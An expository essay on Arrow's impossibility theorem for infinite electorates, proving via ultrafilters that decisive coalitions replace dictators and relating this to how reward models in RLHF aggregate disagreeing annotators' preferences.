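# Arrow's theorem with infinitely many voters, and what it means for combining human values into one AI objective

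## Arrow's conditions, ultrafilters, and how AI systems combine people's values

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group can combine its members' preferences into one collective preference. Its best-known result is a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1950. Suppose a finite group wants a method that can combine its members' rankings, whatever they are, and that meets two conditions that look mild. Arrow proved that if there are three or more things to rank, every such method has a dictator, one fixed member whose preferences always prevail.

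Arrow's theorem depends on the group being finite. In 1970 Peter Fishburn showed that an infinite group can meet the same conditions without a dictator. Kirman and Sondermann (1972), in *Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators*, showed that a structured family of coalitions, called an ultrafilter, takes the dictator's place. Economists often use infinite populations to model very large ones. The old problem of combining preferences has recently become a practical one for AI developers, who train their systems on the judgments of people who disagree.

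### A majority vote that runs in a circle

Call the set of voters the electorate and the things they rank the alternatives. Each voter ranks all the alternatives from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and a profile is a list giving every voter's ranking. The classic example of a troublesome profile goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) opens with it:

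| Voter | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose the voters compare the alternatives two at a time by majority vote. Voters 1 and 3 prefer A to B, so A beats B by two to one. Voters 1 and 2 prefer B to C, so B beats C by the same margin. But voters 2 and 3 prefer C to A, so C beats A, also by two to one. The majority preferences form a cycle, even though each voter's ranking is consistent. No alternative is best, because whichever one is chosen, a majority prefers another.

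There are many other ways to count votes, and they can produce different rankings from the same votes. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 23 voters: four rank the alternatives ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. The Borda count, which gives an alternative two points for each voter who puts it first and one for each who puts it second, yields the group ranking CBA. Instant runoff, which removes the alternative with the fewest first places and then counts again, yields ABC. Ranked pairs, which keeps the majority results but drops the narrowest one in a cycle, yields BCA. Condorcet and his successors examined such methods one at a time, whereas Arrow started with properties that a method ought to have and asked which methods could have them all.

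### Arrow's conditions and his theorem

A social welfare function is a rule that turns every profile into one complete and transitive group ranking. Complete means that for any two alternatives, the group prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitive means that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. With three alternatives, each voter has 13 possible rankings, counting ties, so a rule for just three voters must handle 13³, or 2,197, profiles. Pairwise majority voting is not a social welfare function because it produces a cycle on some of those profiles.

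Arrow placed two conditions on the rule, here in the form that Eastaugh (2024), in *Arrow's Theorem, Ultrafilters, and Reverse Mathematics*, gives them:

- Unanimity: if every voter strictly prefers x to y, so does the group ranking.
- Independence: the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how the voters rank x and y. If two profiles agree, voter by voter, on x against y, then the two group rankings agree on x against y too.

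Independence is the more questionable of the two conditions, and the Borda count violates it. In the 23-voter example, C beats B by 25 points to 24. If the four voters who ranked CAB switch to ACB, they still prefer C to B, but C loses four points and B loses none, so B now beats C by 24 to 21. Independence forbids this kind of reversal. However, a voter who puts several alternatives between C and B may well be expressing something about how far apart the two are, and a rule that satisfies independence cannot use that information.

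A dictator is a voter d such that, in every profile and for every pair of alternatives x and y, if d strictly prefers x to y, then so does the group ranking. Other voters can still affect how the group ranks alternatives between which d is indifferent. The definition requires the group ranking to agree with d's strict preferences, but doesn't require d to cause that agreement, so it can give odd results when only some profiles can occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a three-person committee in which one member always copies whoever sits closest. That member is on the winning side of every majority vote and so counts as a dictator, despite only following someone else. This can't happen if every profile is possible, because a dictator then gets their way even when everyone else wants the opposite.

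We call a social welfare function an Arrow-consistent rule if it is defined on all admissible profiles, with three or more alternatives, and satisfies unanimity and independence. This definition allows a dictator but does not require one. Arrow's theorem is that every Arrow-consistent rule on a finite electorate has a dictator.

Some of the requirements are easy to satisfy. A rule that always returns the same fixed ranking satisfies independence but fails unanimity, because it ignores the voters. Pairwise majority voting satisfies both conditions but does not always produce a ranking, because majority preferences can form a cycle. The Borda count always produces a ranking and respects unanimity but fails independence. With only two alternatives, majority voting meets all the requirements, since a cycle needs at least three.

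### Decisive coalitions and ultrafilters

Looking at groups of voters rather than individuals helps show what could replace a dictator in an infinite electorate. A coalition is any set of voters, and it is decisive if its members' shared strict preference always becomes the collective preference, whatever everyone else thinks. Unanimity means the whole electorate is decisive, and a dictator is a decisive coalition with one member.

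Kirman and Sondermann's result is that the decisive coalitions of any Arrow-consistent rule form an ultrafilter. An ultrafilter on an electorate is a family of coalitions with these properties:

- It contains the whole electorate and does not contain the empty set.
- If it contains a coalition, it contains every larger coalition that includes that one.
- If it contains two coalitions, it contains their intersection, the set of voters who belong to both.
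- Of any coalition and its complement (everyone outside it), it contains exactly one.

Grossi (2021), in *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory*, traces the idea of an ultrafilter to work by Cartan in 1937 and explains it as a way to make precise which sets count as "large". Most of the properties fit that reading easily, but the requirement that the intersection of two large sets also be large fails if "large" means a majority. Among three voters, {1, 2} and {1, 3} are both majorities, but their intersection, {1}, is not, so the majorities do not form an ultrafilter.

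Take the family of all coalitions that contain voter 2. Three voters can form eight coalitions, counting the empty one, and these pair off as complements:

| In the family | Complement, not in the family |
|---|---|
| {2} | {1, 3} |
| {1, 2} | {3} |
| {2, 3} | {1} |
| {1, 2, 3} | the empty set |

All four properties hold. This is a principal ultrafilter, meaning one made up of all the coalitions that contain one fixed voter. If these are the decisive coalitions of a rule, then {2} is decisive and voter 2 is a dictator. The only other ultrafilters on this electorate are the principal ones for voters 1 and 3. An ultrafilter that contained none of {1}, {2} and {3} would have to contain their complements, including {2, 3} and {1, 3}. It would then also contain the intersection of those two, which is {3}, a contradiction. Every ultrafilter on a larger finite electorate is also principal.

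An infinite electorate also allows free ultrafilters, which contain no finite coalition and so no coalition of just one voter. By the rule about complements, a free ultrafilter contains every coalition that leaves out only finitely many voters. If the voters are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on without end, one such coalition is all voters from number one million onwards. When the decisive coalitions of a rule form a free ultrafilter, those voters can settle any matter on which they agree, whatever the first million voters prefer.

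A free ultrafilter must contain every coalition that leaves out only finitely many voters, but this rule doesn't settle whether it contains the even-numbered voters or the odd-numbered ones, since each group leaves out infinitely many. Because the two groups are complements, the ultrafilter must contain exactly one of them, but the definition doesn't determine which. If it contains the evens, it must also contain exactly one of their two halves, the multiples of four (0, 4, 8, ...) or the rest (2, 6, 10, ...). This halving can continue indefinitely. After twenty splits, the ultrafilter contains a coalition of fewer than one voter in a million, evenly spaced along the line, that is as decisive as the whole electorate. The halving never reaches a single voter, which is consistent with the intersection property because that property covers only finitely many coalitions at a time.

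A free ultrafilter also avoids Condorcet's cycle. Let voters 0, 3, 6, ... rank the alternatives ABC, voters 1, 4, 7, ... rank them BCA, and voters 2, 5, 8, ... rank them CAB. Each ranking has the support of a third of the electorate, so a vote by shares would produce the same cycle as before. Suppose instead that the group prefers x to y exactly when the voters who prefer x to y form a coalition in the ultrafilter. Exactly one of the three classes is in the ultrafilter, by the same reasoning as for evens and odds. If it is the class of voter 0, the group ranking is ABC. There is no cycle and no dictator, but the group adopts the ranking of one third of the voters even though the other two thirds all prefer C to A. Which third prevails depends on the ultrafilter. Nobody can fully specify a free ultrafilter on all the coalitions of such an electorate, and mathematicians can prove that one exists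 only by using the axiom of choice or a weaker relative of it.

### Training an AI system on many people's judgments

Value learning means inferring from human judgments or behaviour what an AI system should aim at. One common form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to turn a language model that only continues text into one that answers people usefully. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. Annotators compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a learned function r that gives each response a single number. They then train the language model to produce responses with high scores, with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from the original model.

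The scores are usually fitted with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers response y to response z is 1/(1 + e^−(r(y) − r(z))). If there are only two responses and 60 per cent of the comparisons favour y, the fitted gap r(y) − r(z) is the logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. The gap is the same whether every annotator is unsure and picks y six times in ten, or 60 per cent of annotators firmly prefer y and 40 per cent firmly prefer z. Halpern and colleagues point out that the standard method assumes the first case, treating conflicting answers as noisy readings of one shared opinion. If the annotators really disagree, there is no shared opinion to recover, and the score is a compromise between people who want different things. Later training can make the model favour the majority's choice much more strongly. In the formula that Halpern and colleagues give for the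 ideal result, a strength setting of 10 would turn the 60–40 split into odds of roughly 58 to 1 in favour of y, for a model that began with no preference between the two.

This is aggregation in the social choice sense. Because the scores are ordinary numbers, they always rank the responses, possibly with ties, and never form a cycle. If a reward model is trained on equal numbers of comparisons from each of Condorcet's three voters for each pair of alternatives, the best fit gives A, B and C the same score. Under ideal conditions, the fitted order is the same as the Borda count's. Some developers start from a written list of principles instead of case-by-case comparisons, but Conitzer and colleagues observe that someone must still decide whose principles to include and how to combine them.

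### The question an infinite electorate raises

Conitzer and colleagues take the relevant group to be everyone the system will affect, of whom the annotators are at best a sample. If one models that group as infinite, Arrow's obstacle may vanish, persist or stop mattering. It may vanish because, as Fishburn showed, Arrow-consistent rules without a dictator exist on infinite electorates. It may persist because those rules have ever-smaller decisive coalitions, for which Kirman and Sondermann coined the phrase "invisible dictators". And it may not matter if the methods developers actually use never satisfied Arrow's conditions. Taylor (2009), in *Ultrafilters and the Infinite*, finds the theorem mathematically more natural with infinitely many voters than with finitely many, and considers the corollary about finite groups the disquieting part. That is a judgment about the mathematics, and it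 leaves open what anyone designing a system should conclude.

Few people have worked on both infinite electorates and the problem of combining human values in AI. Conitzer and colleagues describe the research communities behind value alignment, human feedback and social choice as "mostly disjoint", and work that connects these fields tends to assume finitely many voters. Mishra's *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies Arrow's theorem to human feedback and draws the usual conclusion that the rule must be dictatorial, which holds only for finitely many people. The Stanford textbook chapter *Aggregation*, which teaches social choice to students of preference learning, likewise numbers its voters from 1 to n. Theorists of judgment aggregation, who study how groups combine yes-or-no verdicts on connected propositions, still use ultrafilters, as in *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely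 Modal Judgments* (2026). Commenters on online forums have pointed out the infinite version of Arrow's theorem, but as of December 2026 no published paper seems to have applied it to value learning. *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) perhaps comes closest. It uses ultrafilters to decide elections, but the voters are the environments in which an artificial agent acts, not people.

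## Why Arrow's conditions produce an ultrafilter: the Kirman-Sondermann theorem

Kirman and Sondermann proved a theorem that covers both finite and infinite electorates. If there is at least one voter and there are at least three alternatives, the decisive coalitions of any Arrow-consistent rule form an ultrafilter, and this ultrafilter is principal if and only if the rule has a dictator.

Unanimity and independence each concern one pair of alternatives at a time, and neither mentions any coalition smaller than the whole electorate. The ultrafilter structure appears when we also require the group ranking to be transitive on every profile. To prove this, we work out what the group ranking has to be on a few carefully chosen profiles. Eastaugh writes out most of these profiles in full. Abramsky (2014), in *Arrow's Theorem by Arrow Theory*, gives a shorter argument for one step, and the proof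 below combines the two.

### A coalition that wins once is decisive

A coalition S wins x over y in a profile if everyone in S strictly prefers x to y, everyone else strictly prefers y to x, and the group strictly prefers x to y. If S wins x over y in one profile, it does so in every profile where everyone in S strictly prefers x to y and everyone else strictly prefers y to x. Each voter ranks x and y the same way in all these profiles, so by independence the group does too.

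The win also carries over to other pairs. Suppose S wins x over y, let z be a third alternative, and consider this profile (any further alternatives can sit at the bottom of every ranking):

| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| S | x y z |
| Everyone else | y z x |

The group prefers x to y, because S wins that pair. It prefers y to z by unanimity, because every voter does. By transitivity it prefers x to z. But the members of S are the only voters who prefer x to z, so S has now won x over z, and by independence it always will. A similar profile replaces the winning alternative instead of the losing one:

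| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| S | z x y |
| Everyone else | y z x |

Here every voter prefers z to x, so the group ranks z above x and x above y, and therefore z above y. This makes S decisive for z over y. Repeating these two replacements extends the result to every other pair, including the reverse of the original: from x over y to x over z, then to y over z, then to y over x.

Abramsky calls this property local neutrality. Arrow's conditions don't assume that the rule treats all pairs of alternatives alike, and for some purposes we might not want it to. Suppose a rule lets the residents of a small town overrule the rest of the country on whether the town builds a library or a swimming pool. If the same rule also ranks national policies and satisfies Arrow's conditions, the residents can overrule the country on those too.

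So far S prevails when everyone else is united against it. To be decisive, it must also prevail when the others are divided or indifferent. That sounds like an easier task, but nothing yet excludes a rule that responds perversely to extra support. Take any profile in which all of S strictly prefer x to y, whatever the others think, and change only the position of z:

| Voters | Ranking, best first |
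|---|---|
| S | x z y |
| Everyone else | z first, then x and y as in the original profile |

Everyone in S prefers x to z and everyone else prefers z to x, so S prevails and the group prefers x to z. Every voter prefers z to y, so by unanimity the group does too, and by transitivity it prefers x to y. Each voter ranks x and y as they did in the original profile, so by independence the group also preferred x to y there. S is therefore decisive.

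One profile is thus enough to test whether a coalition is decisive. If its members rank x above y and everyone else ranks y above x, the coalition is decisive exactly when the group prefers x to y.

### The properties of an ultrafilter

By unanimity, the whole electorate is decisive. The empty coalition is not decisive, because it has no members to disagree and so counts as agreeing on everything. If it were decisive, the group would have to prefer x to y and y to x at once.

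Any superset T of a decisive set S is also decisive, and proving this doesn't require constructing a new profile. Whenever everyone in T strictly prefers x to y, so does everyone in S, and therefore so does the group.

For intersections, let S and T both be decisive and consider four kinds of voter:

| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| In both S and T | z x y |
| In S only | x y z |
| In T only | y z x |
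| In neither | y x z |

Everyone in S prefers x to y and everyone in T prefers z to x, so the group shares both preferences and, by transitivity, prefers z to y. Only the voters in both S and T prefer z to y, and everyone else prefers y to z. The group has therefore sided with the intersection against all other voters on one pair, which is enough to make the intersection decisive. The intersection can't be empty, because then every voter would prefer y to z and the group ranking would violate unanimity.

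The first three rows of this table are Condorcet's cycle with the letters changed. If each of those rows has one voter and the last row has none, S and T are two of the three possible two-voter majorities. The third consists of the voter in S only and the voter in T only, who both prefer y to z. Majority voting gives all three majorities what they want and produces a cycle. Under a rule that always returns a transitive ranking, if S and T prevail, the third majority must lose to the single voter who is in both S and T.

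It remains to show that of a coalition S and its complement, exactly one is decisive:

| Voters | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| S | y z x |
| Everyone else | x y z |

By unanimity the group prefers y to z. Because the group ranking is complete, the group either strictly prefers y to x or ranks x at least as high as y. In the first case, the group ranking matches S's preference on that pair, so S is decisive. In the second, x is strictly above z by transitivity, because y is strictly above z. The group ranking then matches the preference of everyone outside S on x and z, so the complement of S is decisive. S and its complement can't both be decisive, because any two decisive coalitions have a member in common.

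An online essay, *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (2009), points out that this step rules out a tie when two camps have opposite strict preferences. Arrow's definition permits ties, and a tie seems natural when two voters disagree. But suppose one camp is S and the other is everyone else. If the group tied x and y, it would have to rank x above z, siding with the second camp against S. That would make the second camp decisive, so the group should have ranked x above y.

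The step about complements is also the only one that needs full transitivity, since the others only chain strict preferences together. Noguchi (2010), in *Generic Impossibility of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, recounts that Hansson in 1976 required transitivity only of the group's strict preferences. The decisive coalitions then form a filter, which has the other properties of an ultrafilter but may contain neither a coalition nor its complement. An example is a committee of two in which each member has a veto and neither is a dictator. The group prefers x to y if both members do, and is indifferent when they disagree. On the last profile, with one member in S and the other outside it, the group is indifferent between x and y and between x and z, yet prefers y to z. Its strict preferences contain no cycle, but it has no ranking because its indifference is not transitive.

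Every profile in the proof involves three alternatives, and the theorem fails with only two. Konieczny (2013), in *Applications of Ultrafilters in Ergodic Theory and Combinatorial Number Theory*, points to weighted votes between two options, where one option wins if its supporters' total weight exceeds a threshold. Suppose three shareholders own 40, 35 and 25 per cent of a company and a motion needs more than 50. Any two of them can carry it but nobody can alone, so the winning coalitions are not an ultrafilter. With two options, this never leads to a contradiction in any profile.

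A dictator exists exactly when the ultrafilter of decisive coalitions is principal. If d is a dictator, {d} is decisive, and so is every coalition that contains d. A coalition without d is not decisive, because its complement contains d. So the ultrafilter is principal. Conversely, a principal ultrafilter contains {d} for some voter d, so {d} is decisive and d is a dictator.

### Splitting the electorate into finitely many groups

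If we divide an electorate, finite or infinite, into finitely many groups that do not overlap, exactly one of the groups is decisive. Two groups can't both be decisive, because any two decisive coalitions share a voter. If no group were decisive, all their complements would be, and so would the intersection of those complements. But every voter belongs to some group and so is missing from that group's complement. The intersection is therefore empty, and an empty coalition can't be decisive.

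Arrow's theorem follows immediately. If each voter in a finite electorate is put in a group of their own, exactly one group is decisive, and its only member is the dictator. The argument fails for an infinite electorate because the same division produces infinitely many groups, and an ultrafilter need only be closed under intersections of finitely many coalitions. This is why Fishburn's rules without a dictator are possible. In *Arrow's Theorem, Weglorz' Models and the Axiom of Choice*, Brunner and Mihara (2000) call a set of at least two voters "Arrow finite" if every Arrow-consistent rule on it has a dictator. Given a weak form of the axiom of choice, this is equivalent to the set being finite.

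The partition lemma still applies to an infinite electorate, although the corollary does not. Suppose infinitely many voters are divided among 200 countries. Then the residents of exactly one country are decisive, meaning that when they all prefer x to y, the group does too, even if everyone in the other 199 countries prefers y to x. If the rule has no dictator, that country must have infinitely many residents, since otherwise one could split it into individuals, one of whom would be a dictator. Arrow's conditions don't otherwise determine which country it is.

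The decisive country matters even if its residents rarely agree on anything, because the voters can also be sorted by how they vote. Three alternatives allow 13 rankings, so sorting by both country and ranking divides the electorate into at most 2,600 sets. Exactly one of these sets is decisive, and it lies within the decisive country. On every profile, then, the group ranking agrees with all the strict preferences of some set of residents of that country who rank the alternatives the same way. This set may differ between profiles, but its members always come from the same country.

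An Arrow-consistent rule therefore cannot produce a compromise ranking. Suppose half the voters rank four alternatives ABCD and the other half rank them DBCA. Everyone ranks B second, and the Borda count ranks it first. But an Arrow-consistent rule must return either ABCD or DBCA, because one of the two halves is decisive. The same holds for any finite number of alternatives, because there are then finitely many possible rankings.

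*Classification Aggregation with Multiple Memberships* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a different problem, in which voters sort a finite set of objects into categories and a rule must combine their sortings into one. The voters who put an object in the same category form a group, and for each object exactly one such group belongs to the ultrafilter. Because there are finitely many objects, the intersection of these groups is also in the ultrafilter. It therefore has at least one member, whose own sorting is identical to the collective one. Maniquet and Mongin had shown in 2016 that for finitely many voters any such rule satisfying counterparts of Arrow's conditions is dictatorial. The 2026 paper shows that their theorem holds only for finite populations.

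The lemma is nearly a definition. Konieczny remarks that a family of coalitions is an ultrafilter if and only if, however the electorate is divided into three parts (some perhaps empty), the family contains exactly one of them. Dividing it into two parts isn't enough. With three voters, the family of majorities contains exactly one side of every two-way split, but it contains none of the parts when each voter is a separate part. Brunner and Mihara mention another equivalent description, which gives each coalition a weight of 1 if it is in the ultrafilter and 0 if it isn't. The weights of coalitions that don't overlap add up, as shares of a population do, but however the electorate is divided into finitely many groups, one group has all the weight.

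### From an ultrafilter back to a rule

Conversely, every ultrafilter on an electorate is the family of decisive coalitions of some Arrow-consistent rule. Under this rule, the group ranks x at least as high as y exactly when the voters who rank x at least as high as y form a coalition in the ultrafilter.

The resulting ranking is complete. If the set of voters who rank x at least as high as y is not in the ultrafilter, then its complement, the set of voters who strictly prefer y to x, is. The set of voters who rank y at least as high as x contains that complement, so it is also in the ultrafilter, and the group ranks y at least as high as x.

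The group's ranking is transitive. Suppose the group ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z. The voters who agree with the first ranking form a set in the ultrafilter, as do those who agree with the second, so the intersection of the two sets is also in the ultrafilter. Everyone in the intersection ranks x at least as high as z, because individual rankings are transitive. By the superset property, the group does too.

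Unanimity holds because if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the set of voters who rank x at least as high as y is the whole electorate, and the set who rank y at least as high as x is empty. Independence holds because the definition uses only how voters rank x against y.

Finally, the decisive coalitions are exactly the members of the ultrafilter. If S is a member and everyone in S strictly prefers x to y, the set of voters who rank x at least as high as y contains S, so it is in the ultrafilter. The set of voters who rank y at least as high as x is disjoint from S, so it is not in the ultrafilter. The group therefore strictly prefers x to y, which makes S decisive. If S is not a member, its complement is a member and therefore decisive. Two disjoint coalitions cannot both be decisive, so S is not decisive.

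Konieczny notes that this argument also works for other kinds of relations, such as belonging to the same category. The relation must be defined by conditions that each concern a few alternatives at a time and hold for all alternatives. If every voter's judgment meets these conditions, so does the group's.

Together, the theorem and its converse show that an infinite electorate has an Arrow-consistent rule without a dictator if and only if it has a free ultrafilter. They also make it possible to count such rules by counting ultrafilters. According to Noguchi, Hansson found that an electorate of infinite size κ, ranking finitely many alternatives, has 2^(2^κ) Arrow-consistent rules with a free ultrafilter, the same as its total number of Arrow-consistent rules. Even if the voters can be numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, there are more such rules than points on a line.

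### Ties, and rules that share an ultrafilter

If no voter is indifferent between x and y, the ultrafilter determines how the group ranks them. The voters who prefer x and the voters who prefer y form complementary sets, so exactly one of the sets is decisive, and the group adopts its preference. Therefore, if voters may not submit ties, there is exactly one Arrow-consistent rule for each ultrafilter.

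When voters can be indifferent, any pair of alternatives divides them into three groups: those who prefer x, those who prefer y, and those who don't mind. By the partition lemma exactly one of these is decisive. If it is the group of indifferent voters, no decisive coalition has a strict preference to impose, and the theorem leaves the verdict open. The rule in the converse declares a tie, but other rules break it in some way. Mihara (1997), in *Anonymity and Neutrality in Arrow's Theorem with Restricted Coalition Algebras*, describes several. Suppose voter 2 of three is the dictator and is indifferent between x and y, while voter 1 prefers x and voter 3 prefers y:

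| Who or what decides | Group's verdict |
|---|---|
| Voter 2 only | Tie |
| Voter 2, then voter 1 | x |
| Voter 2, then voter 3 | y |
| Voter 2, then alphabetical order | x |

All four rules satisfy unanimity and independence and have the same decisive coalitions, those that contain voter 2. The alphabetical rule shows that local neutrality is limited to cases where a decisive coalition has a strict preference. In those cases the rule treats all pairs of alternatives alike, but when everyone is indifferent it favours x because of its name.

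Eisermann's *Arrovian Juntas* (2018) lists all the rules for finite electorates under a slightly stronger form of unanimity, in which the group must also rank x at least as high as y whenever every voter does. This excludes alphabetical order as a tie-breaker. The remaining rules are chains of voters, in which each voter decides only what all the earlier ones left tied. With three voters, there are five chains that begin with voter 2 (2 alone, 2-1, 2-3, 2-1-3 and 2-3-1), so five rules share one ultrafilter. In an infinite electorate, the links of a chain can also be ultrafilters. For example, a rule may have an ordinary dictator at the top and a free ultrafilter that breaks the dictator's ties. Its decisive coalitions are still exactly those that contain the dictator, so they don't determine how those ties are broken.

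### When a rule recognises only some coalitions

In Kirman and Sondermann's theorem, every set of voters is a coalition and every assignment of rankings to voters is a possible profile. This is a strong assumption for an infinite electorate, because most of those sets have no description that anyone could write down. Armstrong (1980) relaxed it in *Arrow's theorem with restricted coalition algebras*. A coalition algebra is a collection of coalitions that includes the whole electorate and is closed under union, intersection and complement. Mihara suggests thinking of the coalitions in the algebra as those a planner can observe. A profile is admissible if, for every x and y, the voters who rank x at least as high as y form a coalition in the algebra. The rule only has to give a ranking for admissible profiles.

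The theorem still holds after this change. The decisive coalitions within the algebra form an ultrafilter on it, meaning that they satisfy the defining properties of an ultrafilter for all coalitions in the algebra. The proof needs hardly any adjustment, because each of its profiles divides the electorate into at most four groups, which can be formed from coalitions in the algebra by taking intersections and complements. Eastaugh restricts the profiles even further. The rule only has to cover every profile produced by dividing the electorate into a few coalitions from the algebra and giving each a different ranking. For a countable algebra, a countable list of profiles can meet this requirement.

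Mihara reports that Armstrong's original statement contained an error, which Armstrong corrected in *Precisely dictatorial social welfare functions* (1985). In the corrected version, if the set of voters who strictly prefer x to y is in the ultrafilter, then the group strictly prefers x to y. The converse can fail, as it does when something other than the ultrafilter breaks a tie.

How much the theorem implies depends on the algebra. Suppose the voters are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the algebra consists of the finite coalitions and those that leave out only finitely many voters. The only free ultrafilter on this algebra consists of the coalitions that leave out finitely many voters. With finitely many alternatives, a profile is admissible only if all but finitely many voters share one ranking, and the group adopts that ranking. The rule seems unobjectionable only because hard cases,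 such as a profile that sets the even-numbered voters against the odd-numbered ones, are not admissible.

The word "dictator" can be misleading when the algebra is very small. If the algebra contains only the empty set and the whole electorate, all voters have the same ranking in every admissible profile. Unanimity then ensures that the social ranking follows each voter's strict preferences, so, as Mihara points out, every voter is a dictator by definition. Something similar happens with the 200 countries if the algebra contains only unions of whole countries. The residents of each country then always vote alike, and the infinite electorate behaves like one of 200 voters. Exactly one country is decisive, and each of its residents formally counts as a dictator, although none of them could get their way against their neighbours. To avoid this, Mihara suggests including every single-voter coalition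 in the algebra. A rule then has a dictator only if some coalition of one is decisive, as in the original theorem.

Armstrong's framework also allows for coalitions too small to matter. Noguchi describes these as forming an ideal, meaning that any part of a negligible coalition is negligible, and so is the union of any two negligible coalitions. If the rule disregards the preferences of negligible coalitions, none of them can be decisive. Kirman and Sondermann had already studied a case of this kind, in which the voters form a continuum and each voter is negligible. No voter can then be a dictator, and since any finite set of voters is also negligible, the ultrafilter of decisive coalitions must be free.

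## The view that an infinite electorate escapes Arrow's impossibility

Arrow's theorem shows that no rule can at once handle every profile, return a complete and transitive ranking, satisfy unanimity and independence, and have no dictator. There are reasons to want each of these properties. The theorem also requires a finite electorate, which nobody wants for its own sake. A defender of this view can therefore argue that if the properties conflict only in finite electorates, the ideal of collective choice they describe is coherent, and Arrow discovered a limitation of finite groups.

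The main support for this view is Peter Fishburn's 1970 possibility theorem. It shows that for any infinite electorate and any finite set of three or more alternatives, there is a rule that handles every combination of individual rankings and meets Arrow's other conditions without having a dictator. Eastaugh reports that Julian Blau apparently knew this by 1960 but never published a proof.

Every ultrafilter yields an Arrow-consistent rule, so the proof only needs a free ultrafilter on the electorate. The construction starts with all the coalitions that leave out finitely many voters. Any finite number of these have infinitely many voters in common. It then goes through the other coalitions one at a time, adding either the coalition or its complement, whichever keeps all such intersections infinite. At least one of the two always works. If neither did, the coalition would share only finitely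 many voters with some finite intersection F of coalitions already chosen, and its complement would share only finitely many with another, G. Then only finitely many voters would be in both F and G, which is impossible because the overlap of F and G is also a finite intersection of chosen coalitions. The axiom of choice lets the process continue through every coalition, and the result is a free ultrafilter.

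### What the rule secures

Having no dictator is usually a weak guarantee. When three people choose between two options by majority vote, none of them is a dictator, but any two can overrule the third. Fishburn's theorem might seem to allow something similar, with a group of two voters, or two million, acting together as a dictator.

Eastaugh proves that it doesn't, at least for countable societies. In these, one can list the voters, the coalitions and the profiles as a first, a second, a third and so on, and each single voter counts as a coalition. For an Arrow-consistent rule on such a society, the following are equivalent:

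- No voter is a dictator.
- For some fixed number k, no group of k or fewer voters always gets its way.
- No finite group of voters always gets its way.
- Whenever all but finitely many voters strictly prefer x to y, so does the group.

The last of these is the cofinite coalitions property, where "cofinite" means that a coalition leaves out only finitely many voters. It follows quickly from the partition lemma, though it looks much stronger than the first property. By the lemma, any decisive finite coalition would contain a dictator, so if there is no dictator, the complement of every finite coalition is decisive.

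This also partly answers the common complaint that the choice of ultrafilter is arbitrary. Eastaugh concedes that when a coalition and its complement are both infinite and the same size, there seems no reason to call either the majority. But cofinite coalitions "clearly constitute a majority", and every free ultrafilter contains all of them. Eastaugh therefore describes containing all cofinite coalitions as a version of Condorcet consistency, the requirement that a rule respect majority preferences.

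It is a very weak version, though. Suppose every hundredth voter prefers y to x and all the others prefer x to y. Most people would call that a 99 per cent majority for x, but there are infinitely many dissenters, so the cofinite coalitions property doesn't apply. Depending on the free ultrafilter, either the 99 per cent or the one per cent can prevail. The property guarantees only that a dissenting group must be infinite to prevail.

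The rule built from a free ultrafilter is also stable in a way no finite election can be. Adding or removing finitely many voters never moves a coalition into or out of a free ultrafilter, so the group ranking stays the same even if a million ballots are lost, forged or filled in by mistake.

Such a rule works like a limit. If the rankings of voters 0, 1, 2 and so on eventually settle on a single ranking, the group adopts it, and the ultrafilter supplies an answer for sequences that never settle. In *Social choice with infinite populations*, Chichilnisky and Heal (1997) build rules that take the limit of individual preferences where it exists and a generalisation of the limit where it doesn't. These rules have no dictator, respect unanimity and are continuous, meaning that a small change in preferences changes the outcome only slightly. An infinite population therefore also allows rules without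 a dictator under requirements that differ from Arrow's.

### Strategic voting

Arrow's theorem takes the voters' rankings as given, but voters may misreport them to get a better result. Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved a theorem about misreporting that closely resembles Arrow's but applies to social choice functions, which pick a single winner from each profile. If a finite electorate uses such a function to choose among three or more alternatives, each of which can win, then either there is a dictator or some voter can sometimes gain by lying.

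Pazner and Wesley (1977), in *Stability of social choices in infinitely large societies*, showed that this theorem also fails for infinite electorates. According to Mihara (2001), in *Existence of a Coalitionally Strategyproof Social Choice Function*, they gave a concrete example of a rule that has no dictator and that no single voter can gain by manipulating, and then proved that there are also rules that no coalition can manipulate.

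With infinitely many voters, a rule that no single voter can manipulate is easy to construct. One such rule picks the alphabetically first alternative among those that infinitely many voters rank first. One ballot can't change whether a number is infinite, so no single voter can affect the outcome, whether by lying or by voting honestly. A large enough group can still manipulate the rule. Suppose the even-numbered voters rank B first, and the odd-numbered voters rank C first, A second and B third. B and C each have infinitely many first places, so B wins. If the odd-numbered voters all pretend to rank A first, A wins, and they prefer A to B.

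Pazner and Wesley ruled this out with a free ultrafilter. The winner is the alternative whose first-place supporters form a coalition in the ultrafilter. There is exactly one such alternative, because the voters' first choices divide them into finitely many groups. Suppose x wins and some coalition would prefer y. Voters who rank x first don't belong to that coalition, so they keep voting for x, their own coalition is still in the ultrafilter, and x still wins. In the example, if the ultrafilter contains the set of odd-numbered voters, C wins and they have no reason to lie. If it contains the set of even-numbered voters, B wins whatever the odd-numbered voters report.

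Mihara considers the result for coalitions the important one, because on one interpretation of an infinite electorate a single person accounts for infinitely many of the voters and can coordinate their lies without consulting anyone. The proof also shows that the rule achieves honesty because nobody who could change the outcome wants to, which is equally true of a dictatorship.

Pazner and Wesley's proof for coalitions gives no concrete example. In a 1978 sequel, they defined a rule explicitly and proved the weaker result that, for any countable list of coalitions, on almost every profile no coalition on the list can gain by lying. Mihara points out that this rule picks the same alternative on almost every profile.

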